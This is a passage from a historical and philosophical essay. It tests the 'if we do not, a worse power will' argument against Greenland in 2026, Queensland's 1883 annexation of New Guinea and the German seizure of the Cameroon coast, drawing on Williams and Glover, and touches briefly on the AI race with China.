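# "If we do not, a worse power will": the argument in imperial expansion and in the AI race with China

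## The argument and four questions that test it

The forestalling argument is the claim that we should take or build something because a worse power will if we do not. European governments and colonists often used it in the nineteenth century to defend annexing other people's land, and many American AI companies and officials now use it about China. In 1883 the government of Queensland, then a British colony in Australia, urged the British government by telegram to annex eastern New Guinea before a foreign power did. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, argued in a policy paper that democracies should keep a lead in AI over China because otherwise an authoritarian state would lead.

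Most of the imperial examples come from two contests. The Scramble for Africa was the competition, chiefly among Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, Portugal and Italy, to divide the continent in the 1880s and 1890s. Europeans ruled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, when only Liberia and Ethiopia were still independent. The Great Game was the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia from about the 1830s until 1907, when they settled their claims by treaty. Throughout, Britain feared that Russia might threaten British-ruled India through Afghanistan or Tibet.

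Taking land to forestall a rival was close to a rule of the Scramble. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed to recognise a claim to African territory only if the claimant already had effective control of it. According to Cartwright, in *Scramble for Africa*, the leaders who met there had hoped to restrain colonial activity but instead sped it up. A government could no longer claim a region on paper alone, so it had to get there first, and some governments took land simply to keep a rival out.

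### Greenland in 2026

The argument is still used to justify taking land. On 9 January 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would "do something" about Greenland, a self-governing Danish territory of 57,000 people, whether they liked it or not. *Trump says US will take Greenland the 'easy way or hard way'* (Berry, 2026) quotes his reason as "if we don't do it, Russia or China will take over Greenland". *Trump says Russia or China will occupy Greenland 'if we don't'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a second version from the same meeting, in which Russia or China would occupy the island. Trump said he would prefer a deal, but would otherwise do it "the hard way".

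Trump threatened European allies with tariffs that would last until the United States controlled Greenland. Then, on 22 September, he signed a security agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) points out that the agreement stops short of a takeover. Greenland's parliament ratified it in November, and Denmark's followed unanimously on 19 November. *Denmark Ratifies Trump Deal Over Greenland, Hoping to End Conflict* (Reuters, 2026) lists the terms: a larger American military role, plans for two new bases, permission for a missile defence system, and a new Greenlandic law to screen outside investors on security grounds. Danish sovereignty and the Greenlanders' right to self-determination are unchanged.

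### The four premises

Trump's sentence is short, but anyone who wants to get from it to "so we should take Greenland" needs four separate claims:

1. The rival premise: the rival would act if we held back.
2. The worse-ruler premise: those affected would fare worse under the rival than under us.
3. The prevention premise: our acting first stops the rival, instead of provoking it or moving the contest elsewhere.
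4. The last-resort premise: no milder step, such as a treaty or a guarantee, would do as well.

People who use the argument usually focus on the premise about the rival and assume the other three. Different evidence is relevant to each premise.

Testing the rival premise requires evidence from before the event that the rival had the intention and means to act, such as orders to naval officers, agents collecting treaties from chiefs, or money set aside for an expedition. In the Greenland case there was little such evidence. A week after Trump's remarks, Major General Soren Andersen, head of Denmark's Joint Arctic Command, said his forces saw no Russian or Chinese vessels around the island, though there were some in the Arctic Ocean (Gronholt-Pedersen and Laizans, 2026, *Danish general says there are no Chinese or Russian ships near Greenland*). Danish military intelligence had reported in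 December 2025 that China was not yet militarily present in the Arctic, according to *Here are the 10 most central claims that have shaped the debate*, a fact-check by EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. Both reports come from Danish officials, and Denmark had a reason to play the danger down. The absence of ships in one winter also doesn't show what China will want in 2040. But Trump's claim was about something observable, and the people responsible for monitoring it did not see what he claimed.

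Once a power has taken the land, the rival premise becomes much harder to check. If the rival never comes, the annexation may have kept it away, or it may never have been interested. Nobody can now observe what the rival would have done if the territory had been left alone, so the officials who ordered the annexation can call it a success either way. If the rival then seizes the territory next door, they can count that as proof too, although their own move may have provoked it. Historians can partly test the premise by reading the rival's archives once these open, and by checking whether the rival took similar territories that nobody had claimed. The premise remains partly testable in Greenland because the United States did not annex it, but new bases and investor screening also change what Russia and China might try there.

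The evidence for whether the rival would rule worse includes how each power governed elsewhere at the time, including its taxes, forced labour, land seizures and killings, and whether people living near a border moved towards one ruler or away. What the inhabitants said also counts. A common mistake is to compare our rule only with the rival's and leave out the arrangement people already had. All five parties in Greenland's parliament answered Trump in a joint statement, "We do not want to be Americans, we do not want to be Danes", and asked that Greenlanders decide their own future.

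Timing is the main clue to whether the prevention premise holds. The premise is more plausible if the rival's nearby claims slowed after we moved, and doubtful if they sped up. The rush for territory after the Berlin Conference suggests that a rule rewarding whoever arrives first can cause the advance everyone fears.

The last-resort premise can be tested by looking for available alternatives, and it did badly on Greenland. When Trump heard the objection that the United States already leased bases there and could send as many soldiers as it liked, he answered, "You defend ownership. You don't defend leases". Eight months later he accepted an agreement that builds on a 1951 defence agreement, according to Euronews' *No, Greenland isn't being handed over to Trump* (2026). CBS News' *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S* (2026) reports his announcement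 that it gave "permanent control over security" and met all of his country's concerns. If he was right, ownership had never been necessary. A defender could reply that only the threat of annexation produced the agreement. Perhaps so, but that would justify only the threat, not annexation itself.

### A worked example

A little arithmetic shows how the premises depend on one another. Measure harm to the inhabitants against how they would live with no outside power ruling them. Let our rule do them harm U and the rival's rule harm R, and let p be the chance that the rival comes if we abstain. If we take the land, they suffer U for certain. If we abstain, they suffer R with probability p, so the expected harm is p × R. For the inhabitants, then, taking the land is better only if

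p × R > U, which is the same as p > U / R.

If R is 100 and our rule is nearly as bad, with U = 80, p must exceed 80%. If our rule is much milder, with U = 20, p only has to exceed 20%. A power that governs only slightly better than its rival therefore has to be nearly certain that the rival is coming. An official who doubts the estimate of either U or p should doubt the conclusion more than they would if they considered only the rival.

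To test the prevention premise, suppose that annexing this territory raises by 30 percentage points the chance that the rival seizes a neighbouring land of equal value, where its rule would also do harm of 100. That adds 0.30 × 100 = 30 to the expected harm of annexing. With U = 80, the total is 110. The expected harm of abstaining is at most 100, so annexing fails even if p is 100% and the rival is certain to rule worse. With U = 20, the total is 50, so annexing passes only if p exceeds 50%, up from 20% before.

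The last-resort premise adds a third option to the comparison. Take U = 20 and p = 90%, so that annexing does 20 units of harm and doing nothing does an expected 90. Suppose the powers could instead jointly guarantee the territory's neutrality, and that this would do the inhabitants 5 units of harm and cut the rival's chance of coming to 10%. The expected harm would then be 5 + 10 = 15, which is less than the 20 from annexation.

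The figures are invented, and nobody in the 1880s had a number for p. The sums also leave out gains and losses to the power doing the taking, which in practice drove a good deal of policy. They are mainly useful for showing which errors matter. Whoever estimates U usually proposes to rule, and whoever estimates p often wants the land. Overestimating how much the rival wants the land and underestimating how harshly one would rule it both strengthen the case for taking it.

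### Accuracy and motive

An argument is self-serving when the people who use it gain from its conclusion and hold to it whatever the evidence. Such an argument can still be true. A trader who stands to get a monopoly under the British flag may be right that the French are on their way. Still, a speaker's motive is a reason to give their word less weight and to look for evidence from other sources.

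Three signs help identify self-serving use of the argument: the speaker gains from the conclusion, makes no effort to find out whether the rival is really coming, and keeps the conclusion when the facts offered for it change. Gain alone is weak evidence, since almost anyone who speaks about national security has some stake in it. The third sign is the strongest evidence. If an official wants a territory because of a rival's warships, learns that there are none, and then wants it because warships might come later, the warships probably had little to do with why the official wanted it.

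Greenland shows some of this. The Associated Press reports that Trump and his officials wanted the island for business and mining deals as well as for security. EDMO records him claiming sometimes that the Chinese military was already all around Greenland, and at other times that it would arrive unless the United States took control. He proposed American control in both cases. But he eventually settled for much less than ownership, so he was not wholly indifferent to alternatives.

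### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Philosophers disagree about whether the four premises, even if all true, are enough to justify the conclusion. The best-known version of this dispute concerns a job in a weapons laboratory.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams described the case of George in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's happiness. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife supports the family with a job that puts them all under strain. An older chemist can get him a post in research on chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man without such scruples, who will probably pursue the work with more zeal. The older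 chemist wants George to take the post partly because he is uneasy about the other man. The case contains both the rival premise and the worse-ruler premise on a small scale.

A utilitarian will tell George to accept. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that if I know a worse outcome will follow when I refrain, I am as responsible for it as for anything I do myself. He objects that what George ought to do with his own life would then depend on what other people, including people with bad aims, are planning. He adds that utilitarianism treats George's opposition to these weapons as one more preference to weigh, when it is a commitment on which he has built part of his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, in the literal sense of the word, and concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

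Williams reaches a different conclusion in a companion case, in which a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. He still insists that if Jim refuses and the soldiers fire, Jim has not made them fire, and that the captain would be lying if he said "you leave me with no alternative."

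Jonathan Glover, also British, takes the other side in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), though critics of empire can still use his paper. He begins with the weapons scientist's excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, and with its use to defend British arms sales to apartheid South Africa. If the excuse is good, he points out, it covers nearly everything, because somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thinks it is hard to refute if you judge acts by their results. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help, he argues, because a full description of the act has to include that someone else would step in, and the question then gives the same answer as judging the act by its results. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, states his position bluntly: "If your action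 would genuinely make no difference, it isn't wrong."

Glover mainly questions the word "genuinely". A scientist who refuses can do other useful work, which the replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle also slightly discredits the field among colleagues and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job intending to work slowly must keep up a deception for years, and may find it hard to confine that deception to the laboratory. Glover also describes spirals, in which one person's act influences others, whose acts influence more people, as when a few sellers start a run on a currency. He admits that these considerations don't always outweigh the reasons for taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might weigh everything and find that he should take it.

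A great power is in a very different position from that scientist. Other governments watch what it does and copy it, so what Glover calls side effects are a large part of the consequences when an empire acts. In the spirals he describes, the prevention premise fails because one power's action leads others to do the same.

Another of his examples deals with the excuse that one's share is too small to count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit feels innocent, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm adds up by degrees, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of the total. The same would apply to a government that takes part of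 a partitioned territory.

Against Williams, Glover argues that keeping one's hands clean can be self-indulgent when other people suffer for it. He says we admire those who refuse to take part in evil, and slide from admiring their character to thinking they chose correctly. He also doubts that a harmful act is worse than an omission with equally foreseeable harm, and he thinks Williams's position depends on that distinction. This is a fair challenge to anyone who would let a brutal rival in for the sake of a good conscience. But Glover's own method requires that the replacement is actually coming and would be worse, and that the side effects are small. Williams stipulates the first two in George's story. He also concedes that such examples exclude other courses of action and leave out how the agent got into the situation. Annexing powers had other courses of action, and had often helped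 to create the situation themselves.

### Whether true premises are enough without consent

Neither the inequality nor the case of George takes into account what the people at risk want. One way to do so is to count the loss of self-government as a harm. Although both foreign rulers would inflict it, counting it raises the threshold for annexing, because annexing makes the loss certain while abstaining only risks it. In the milder example, adding 50 to each side for that loss raises U from 20 to 70 and R from 100 to 150. The chance of the rival's coming must then exceed 70 / 150, or about 47%, up from 20%.

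Many people would say that even this is wrong, because a refusal is a veto that nothing can outweigh. In Williams's case of Jim, the villagers against the wall understand the offer and are begging him to accept it. Williams does not base his verdict on their plea, but it is hard to imagine feeling the same about Jim if they were begging him to leave them alone.

Some of the people whom empires absorbed had asked for protection. Cartwright notes that many African rulers favoured one European power in order to keep another out, so they were making the forestalling argument themselves. When a ruler who understands the terms asks for protection, the outside power can cite the invitation, though it may be unclear how many of the ruler's subjects agreed. When the inhabitants refuse, as Greenland's parties did, the outside power can no longer claim to act on their behalf. It can still claim to be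 protecting itself, as Trump did when he said he did not want Russia or China as a neighbour. But that defence no longer relies on the premise that the rival would be a worse ruler, and it raises the question of how much a state may impose on bystanders for its own safety. The answer is surely very little while a base or a treaty would be enough.

So the argument seems to need consent as well as true premises, except perhaps where the rival's rule would be catastrophic and is imminent, and there is no time to ask. Imperial powers seldom lacked time to ask: the Berlin Conference lasted more than three months, and the powers invited no Africans.

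## New Guinea, 1883–1885: a feared German annexation

In February 1883, Queensland urged Britain to annex eastern New Guinea. The Netherlands already claimed the western half of the island, but no European government had established a claim to the eastern half, whose southern coast faces Queensland across the Torres Strait. Queensland raised the British flag there that April to keep other powers out. Nineteen months later Germany took the north-east, as the colonists had feared, and their fear may have helped bring this about.

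### From a newspaper article to two protectorates

On 27 November 1882 the *Allgemeine Zeitung*, a German newspaper, published an article calling for Germany to annex New Guinea. Its writer borrowed the case from Captain John Moresby, a British naval officer who had called annexation a duty of the English nation, and suggested that Germans could perhaps call that duty theirs "with quite the same right". The *Sydney Morning Herald* printed a translation in February 1883. By then, according to *Queensland's Annexation of Papua* (Overlack, 1978), the Colonial Office in London had considered the article and seen no reason to think that the German government planned such an annexation.

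Sir Thomas McIlwraith, the premier of Queensland, cabled his agent in London that the colony would pay for governing New Guinea and would take possession as soon as Britain agreed. Lord Derby, the Colonial Secretary, wrote back with questions, but McIlwraith did not wait for the letter. On 18 or 19 March the German corvette *Carola* left Sydney for an unannounced destination. Within two days McIlwraith had ordered Henry Chester, the police magistrate on Thursday Island in the Torres Strait, to take possession of everything east of the Dutch border. Chester raised the flag at Port Moresby on 4 April, before thirteen Europeans and about 200 Papuans.

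Derby learned of this from a Reuters telegram in the newspapers. In July he told the House of Lords that Britain would not annex New Guinea. He said that it was too large and too expensive, that nobody knew the interior, and that the inhabitants, whom he put at several million, would certainly object. But he warned other countries that Britain would not regard a settlement on that coast as a friendly act. At the end of the year, delegates from the Australian colonies, New Zealand and Fiji met at a convention in Sydney and called for the immediate annexation of all New Guinea outside the Dutch claim. In 1884 the British government partly gave way, offering a limited protectorate if the colonies would contribute £15,000 a year.

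German sailors raised their flag on Matupi, a small island off New Britain, on 3 November 1884, and on the north-eastern mainland later that month. On 6 November Commodore James Erskine proclaimed a British protectorate over the south-eastern coast. A British official had already proclaimed it on 21 October after misreading a telegram, so the officers had to tell the Papuans that the earlier ceremony had been preliminary.

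### What each government knew

The House of Lords first discussed Queensland's action on 20 April 1883. Lord Carnarvon, a former Colonial Secretary, said that for the moment he did not share the colonists' fear, because Germany had "distinctly repudiated any intention" of annexing New Guinea when the question came up in 1876. Derby replied, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that his department had "no knowledge of any intention on the part of a Foreign Government" to settle there.

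On 1 June Derby telegraphed Queensland to ask what specific information had led it to expect a foreign occupation. The reply cited "general rumours" about Germany and Italy, and a specific one that the *Carola* was leaving Sydney to annex territory. Derby told the Lords on 2 July that he could not find "a shadow of evidence" for the reports and attributed them to the colonists' anxiety. By then Carnarvon had become worried about France, which was expanding in Tonquin (northern Vietnam) and Madagascar. According to Hansard, Derby answered that a country already fighting two colonial wars was unlikely to hurry into a third.

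The *Carola* was poor evidence of a planned German annexation. *Queensland's Annexation of New Guinea in 1883* (Moore, 1984) dates the Queensland Executive Council's approval to 15 March, several days before the ship sailed. Her departure may have hurried the order to Chester, but it cannot have been the reason for the decision. Germany made no official territorial claim in the region in 1883.

A German plan did exist. Van Dijk's *Germany Enters the Colonial Race*, a chapter of the history *Pacific Strife*, traces it to 1880, when the banker Adolph von Hansemann wrote a memorandum at the request of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor. Hansemann proposed that Germany take north-eastern New Guinea and the nearby islands of New Britain and New Ireland. Bismarck's foreign ministry turned him down in February 1881, offering only naval and consular protection. The German parliament had recently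 voted 128 to 112 against supporting even a scheme to rescue a German trading firm in the Pacific. Hansemann and Gerson von Bleichröder, who was Bismarck's private banker, founded a New Guinea consortium anyway in 1882 and worked in secret.

The secret leaked in March 1883, when an Antwerp newspaper reported that a company was forming in Germany to colonise New Guinea. A British diplomat wrote to the Foreign Secretary about it on 31 March, four days before Chester's ceremony, and in May the British ambassador in Berlin also reported on such a company. When Derby dismissed the rumours in July, his government had therefore received two reports that correctly pointed to German interest in New Guinea. He was correct, strictly speaking, that the German government had no plan to annex, since it had refused to back the bankers. But a German colony could still begin without a government plan. Carnarvon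 had just reminded the House that captains, travellers and commercial adventurers had acquired Britain's own colonies without asking the government first.

The rival premise was therefore true of north-eastern New Guinea, although McIlwraith had little evidence for it and Derby had investigated and concluded otherwise. It is much less certain for the south. Queensland's agent had told Derby that the colony's main fear was foreign control of the shore opposite the Torres Strait, but the Germans showed no sign of wanting that shore. Hansemann argued in 1880 that Germany should stop the whole eastern half from becoming British, but he proposed to take only the north-east. In 1884 his company told its explorers to stay away from the south coast because it feared an uproar in Australia, and Bismarck never disputed Britain's claim there.

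Another rumour of German annexation reached Queensland in 1884. This one came from a German official, which nobody ever showed of the story about the *Carola*. On 23 December, after news of the German annexation had arrived, a member named Morehead told the colony's assembly that the acting German consul had spoken to him at a Sydney club. The consul had said that the warship *Elisabeth* had gone north, probably to annex New Britain and New Ireland. Samuel Griffith, who had replaced McIlwraith as premier, said he had seen something similar in the newspapers and taken it for a vague rumour. McIlwraith, now in opposition, called the affair "the grossest piece of treachery" by the British government, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Parliamentary Debates*.

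### Did the fear help to bring the Germans?

German firms had traded in New Britain and the islands around it since the 1870s, mainly in copra, the dried coconut flesh from which oil is pressed. Overlack argues that Australian demands for annexation alarmed these traders, who asked the German government to act, and he calls the result a vicious circle. In an earlier talk, *German New Guinea* (1973), he went further and said that Queensland's annexation had compelled Germany to follow.

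He has good evidence for the traders' alarm. The German consul in Samoa reported it within weeks of Chester's ceremony, and again in August 1883. By then a Sydney newspaper had demanded that Britain annex at least all the islands between Fiji and New Guinea. In April 1883 men from the *Stanley*, a Queensland ship recruiting plantation labourers, had also burned down a German trading station whose agent had refused to let them recruit. Queensland eventually paid £550 in compensation. After repeated requests from the firms, the German government stationed a commissioner and a gunboat at New Britain at the end of 1883.

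Bismarck made much the same forestalling argument, with Britain as the worse power. Van Dijk's next chapter, *The New Guinea Protectorates*, records that the Sydney convention worried him and that he could not believe London had no hand in its resolutions. In January 1885 his government told the British in a diplomatic note that it had placed the New Britain islands under protection to stop Britain from claiming them first. The note is weak evidence of Bismarck's motives because it was written during a quarrel, but the Australian demands had made his excuse plausible.

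Neither government had much else to protect on the mainland. Lord Granville, the British Foreign Secretary, pointed out in January 1885 that there were no German settlements on the north coast. The British population of the south consisted of four sea-cucumber fishermen, two missionaries and a land speculator who said he had bought 7,000 acres for a penny.

But the German plan was older than the scare, and Queensland's annexation at first delayed it. In a letter of June 1884, Hansemann and Bleichröder told Bismarck that they had shelved their preparations because of the annexation and had now resumed them. In the meantime, Britain had disowned Queensland's claim and the mood in Berlin had changed. Overlack thinks the newspaper article of 1882 probably had no influence on Bismarck, and attributes his decision to European and domestic politics. Britain needed German goodwill in its dispute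 with France over Egypt, which gave Bismarck leverage. He was also angry about British treatment of German landowners in Fiji, and public enthusiasm for colonies was growing in Germany. In 1884 he also took territory in Africa, where Queensland had no claims.

The dates also rule out the British protectorate as the cause of Bismarck's decision to annex, which he had made by August. Overlack writes in his 1978 paper that the protectorate, declared on 6 November, prompted the German one a month later. Yet he also quotes Berlin's instruction of 19 August to hoist the flag in New Britain and on the north-east coast.

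The circle probably explains why the traders were so insistent, and perhaps why New Guinea was among the colonies Bismarck sought in 1884, better than it explains why he wanted colonies at all. The same difficulty applies to the worry that American talk of an AI race could make China race, since China may have its own reasons to do so.

The bankers' letter is unusually strong evidence for the prevention premise because it comes from the rival. A British claim did stop the bankers for as long as they thought it might stand. When Bismarck promised his support in August 1884, he limited it to places that no other power claimed. Moore concludes that if Britain had accepted Queensland's annexation, Germany would never have had a colony in northern Melanesia. *German Colonization in the Pacific*, a later account, calls Queensland's action "prescient" and blames the British government for being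 too careful of German feelings. But it also says that Bismarck moved to forestall whatever Britain might do at the colonies' urging, which is a good part of Overlack's case.

Moore's conclusion seems right for the mainland. It is less certain for New Britain and New Ireland, which Chester's proclamation also covered. German firms had dozens of people and trading posts there, and Bismarck treated the islands as non-negotiable. He might have contested a British claim to them, or demanded something elsewhere in return. Queensland and Britain instead announced an annexation and then withdrew it, which frightened the German traders but left the land open to them.

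### Sugar planters and their labourers

Queensland's sugar industry depended on labourers from the Pacific islands. Employers contracted more than 63,000 between 1863 and 1904, and Moore accepts an estimate that 25–30% of these enlistments broke the law in some way. Probably fewer than 5% were kidnappings, but recruiting around New Guinea in 1883 and 1884 was in the violent early stage of the trade, when recruiters reached islands whose people did not yet know what they were being offered.

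Some people immediately suspected that Queensland had annexed New Guinea to get labour. Lord Lamington told the House of Lords in July 1883 that this was the real object, and that a ship had left Queensland to look for workers there as soon as the annexation had taken place. Derby also mentioned the planters' interest when he formally refused the annexation. McIlwraith denied this motive, and in 1888 he was still telling the assembly that no ship had recruited in New Guinea while he was in office.

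Moore checked this against the shipping records. On 21 May 1883 the schooner *Hopeful* landed 102 recruits from New Britain, New Ireland and the Duke of York Islands at Townsville. About ten days later Queensland's acting governor, Sir Arthur Palmer, cabled London that no labourers had come from New Guinea. Moore counted more than 600 people from the islands off New Guinea who entered labour contracts in Queensland during McIlwraith's premiership. Palmer and McIlwraith were denying the trade to these islands, which weakens any defence that "New Guinea" meant only the main island. Both men also employed Islanders themselves.

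Moore calls labour the overriding motive and his evidence conclusive. His figures are conclusive about the denials, but they don't quite settle the motive. The *Hopeful* had sailed on 6 February, before McIlwraith even cabled London, so planters could get workers from the region without annexation. Lord Norton raised this objection in the Lords, asking why Queenslanders could not already take slaves from New Guinea if they wanted to. A British commission on the western Pacific supplied the answer that October when it said annexation would turn the traffic into a coasting trade under Queensland's law alone, outside British control, which would have benefited the planters considerably.

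Governor Musgrave concluded in 1886 that McIlwraith wanted cheap labour. Queensland State Archives' *Despatch from Governor Musgrave to the Secretary of State and Colonies* reports that modern historians tend to agree. The case that the fear was sincere rests mainly on the other colonies. Victoria had no sugar to cut and had imported far fewer Islanders than Queensland, yet its premier convened the Sydney convention, and its newspapers expressed worry about enemy cruisers and escaped convicts from a foreign penal colony.

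McIlwraith's argument shows all three signs of being self-serving. His colony stood to gain. He made little effort to check, though as Derby pointed out, a telegram to London would have delayed him by only 24 hours. After Derby had found nothing behind the rumours, McIlwraith kept insisting that a foreign nation might take New Guinea at any moment. He was right, but he had no better grounds for saying so in July than in March.

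### The boundary of 1885

In early 1885 Britain and Germany seemed close to a serious quarrel. Each accused the other of breaking an understanding, and Britain was raising more flags on islands to the east. Bismarck sent his son Herbert to London in March. On 25 April Granville proposed a line that gave Germany about 67,000 square miles of the mainland and Britain about 63,000, and Germany accepted before the end of the month. Germany gave up the eastern end of the north coast, while Britain gave up two islands and recognised the German claim to the Huon Gulf. A wider agreement in 1886 divided much of the western Pacific into spheres of influence and left Samoa and Tonga neutral.

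A treaty kept Germany away from the Torres Strait, and the boundary it set held until Australian troops occupied German New Guinea in 1914. This counts against the last-resort premise, at least for what Queensland said it feared most. Bismarck had accepted British control of the south coast before Erskine's ships left Sydney, which weakens the objection that Berlin would have conceded less if the British flag had not already been flying there during the negotiations. Granville had also offered in August 1884 to discuss a division, so the two governments could have agreed on a boundary before either raised a flag.

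If the aim was to keep Germany out of New Guinea altogether, a boundary was no substitute for annexation. There were also milder proposals for keeping Germany out. In *Annexation New Guinea*, published in The Queenslander on 14 July 1883, a contributor called the fear of Germany groundless and proposed that the powers control the islands jointly and declare the Pacific neutral. He said Germany already favoured this. He was badly wrong about the fear, because he trusted a comment in a newspaper close to Bismarck that German policy would not change. His remedy may have been sounder, since Britain and Germany agreed to neutral status for two island groups three years later. An earlier British attempt failed in 1876, when the government asked France to respect a claim to New Guinea that Britain was not prepared to enforce, and France would not recognise it. The British ambassador in Paris warned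 that the first sign of a rival would probably be news that "a foreign flag has been hoisted there".

### Papuans under the two flags

Most colonists judged a rival power by what kind of neighbour it would be. A Sydney newspaper said in 1883 that if Britain would not take New Guinea, Germany should have it rather than France, because France would send convicts. The proclamation that Erskine read out in November 1884, however, promised to protect the Papuans' lives and land from lawless settlers. His officers gave the chiefs boiled rice and a copy of the text in English.

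On paper the two administrations were similar. In May 1885 the German emperor gave Hansemann's company the government of the north-east and the sole right to buy land from the inhabitants. Van Dijk notes measures to protect Papuan land, and finds German policy there less violent than in Germany's African colonies. In the south the British banned private land purchases and recruitment for Queensland's plantations, and later forbade Papuans to work for Europeans outside their own districts. Both sides used collective punishment. When the crew of the German gunboat *Hyäne* could not find the killers of a schooner's crew, they burned houses, canoes and crops as a warning. British warships also went on punitive expeditions. The British rules on labour were stricter, but the British administration had hardly any staff and could not have enforced them far from Port Moresby.

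Those were Britain's rules, but McIlwraith had asked Britain to annex New Guinea to Queensland. Sir Arthur Gordon, the British High Commissioner for the western Pacific, wrote to the prime minister in April 1883 that Queenslanders were in the habit of "regarding natives as vermin". Derby also cited the colony's treatment of Aboriginal people and Islanders when he refused the annexation. If Queensland would have governed at least as harshly as the Germans, then U / R in the earlier inequality is 1 or more, and annexation could not have been justified for the Papuans' sake even if a German invasion had been certain.

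The British government did cite one request from inhabitants. In September 1884 it told Berlin that it wanted part of the north coast because the people of the Maclay Coast, east of Astrolabe Bay, had asked for British protection. Seven months later it agreed to a boundary that put those people under German rule.

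## Cameroon and the Congo, 1884: who ruled where Britain did not

The claim that a rival would govern worse is easiest to test in places the rival went on to govern. In the early 1880s the kings of the Cameroon coast offered their country to Britain, which hesitated until Germany took it. In the Congo basin, further south, Britain tried to put Portugal in charge of the river mouth to keep France out, and in the end accepted a private state belonging to King Leopold II of Belgium. Historians know a good deal about how Germany and Leopold ruled, but they can only guess how Britain would have ruled, with its conduct nearby as a partial guide.

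### The Duala kings and Consul Hewett

The Duala lived around the mouth of the Wouri river, where the city of Douala now stands. Their kings had grown rich as middlemen, selling palm oil and ivory from the interior to European traders and not letting those traders go inland to buy for themselves. The two leading kings, whom Europeans called Bell and Akwa, asked Queen Victoria to take over their country. Akwa wrote in August 1879, Bell in March 1881 and both of them in November 1881, according to Bandah Panga, in *Legal analysis of German colonisation*. They wanted British laws, which they hoped would end the local wars. Bandah Panga argues that they were offering to transfer sovereignty, and that none of them wanted colonisation or assimilation. This distinction explains the conditions they set in 1884.

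The British government took years to respond. It was reluctant to pay for another colony, and eventually acted out of fear of France. In June 1883 Percy Anderson, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote that British protectorates on this coast would be unwelcome but French ones would be fatal. Late that year the government decided to accept the kings' offer and chose Edward Hewett, its consul for the region, to make the treaties, but he was ill in England. In March 1884 a member of parliament complained that Hewett had been away for nine months. According to Hansard, a minister replied that Hewett had more or less recovered and that the Foreign Office had found his advice very useful in the meantime.

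Britain and France had negotiated a convention on their interests in West Africa, and German merchants worried that the two countries had divided the whole coast between them. The convention covered only the stretch from Senegal to Sierra Leone, and the governments never ratified it (Foeken 1995, *On the causes of the partition of Central Africa, 1875-85*). The German government asked the merchants of Hamburg and Bremen what protection they wanted. Hamburg asked for treaties with African rulers, warships to enforce them, and a German colony on the bay into which the Wouri flows, according to *Togoland treaty*, King's Collections' exhibition of the official papers. Bismarck sent the explorer Gustav Nachtigal to sign treaties but told London only that Nachtigal would be reporting on German trade.

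Emil Schulze, the German consul in Gabon, reached the Wouri on 9 July 1884. On 11 July Captain Moore of the Royal Navy told Kings Bell and Akwa that Hewett was on his way, and asked them not to make a treaty with anyone else before he came. Bell answered that he might already have made the Germans a conditional promise, so Hewett had better come within a week. On 12 July both kings signed away their sovereignty to the agents of two Hamburg trading firms. Nachtigal raised the German flag on 14 July. Hewett arrived on 19 July, and a week later a French gunboat came to annex the same place.

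Britain was therefore right that another power would take the Cameroon coast, but it misjudged which power it would be. It did claim Ambas Bay, a little to the west, where English Baptists had a settlement called Victoria. Afrolegends' *German Protectorates on the West Coast of Africa* dates that claim to the day Hewett arrived. But by March 1885 a member of parliament was asking whether the government meant to give up the bay to Germany as well, and it later did.

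### What the kings thought they had agreed to

On the morning of 12 July the chiefs had sent Schulze a list of wishes in English, which he signed on behalf of Germany. Kum’a Ndumbe III (2014) prints the full text in *130 ans de résistance anticoloniale au Cameroun*. White men were to stay on the river and leave the inland markets to the Duala. There were to be no customs duties, no changes to marriage and no beatings "without fault". The chiefs also wrote, "Our cultivated ground must not be taken from us". They said that they needed no protection but would like their country "to annex with the Government of any European Power". They had been writing to London for five years, and by then they seem to have been willing to accept any European government.

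The treaty gave the two firms sovereignty, legislation and management over the country "entirely", with a few reservations. The Duala would keep their cultivated land and town sites, the traders would go on paying the kings an annual tax called the coumie, and the new administration would respect local customs "during the first period". The treaty did not mention the ban on trading inland. Bandah Panga argues that the promise to pay the coumie implied the ban, since the coumie was a charge for trading on the coast. That is a generous reading, because the German traders had good reason to keep the document vague. Aitken, in *Treaty of Protection with Chiefs of Cameroon Coast (1884)*, considers the wording deliberately ambiguous, to hide a plan to take the territory and its trade routes.

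The signatures are also weaker evidence of consent than they look. Bell and Akwa owed German traders money for goods supplied on credit. Each king also received a voucher for signing, worth 22,400 marks, or 1,120 kroo, the unit of account in the river trade. Lock Priso, the ruler of Hickory Town on the opposite bank, turned down similar gifts. In August he wrote to the German consul demanding that the Germans take their flag off his land, because "no man buy we". He wanted to keep negotiating with the British. In December German sailors landed and burned Hickory Town.

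The German government blamed British intrigue for the trouble. It had heard that Hewett and a naval captain were telling people they were "great fools for selling themselves to Germany" and would later find that English protection would have been better. Meade, a British official in Berlin for talks on colonial questions, noted the complaint in December 1884 and replied that such words, if spoken, showed only "a not unnatural irritation at being forestalled".

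### Thirty years of German rule

Hewett's reported warning to the Duala was the premise that another power would rule them worse. It proved at least partly right under German rule, since the Duala came to regret the treaty.

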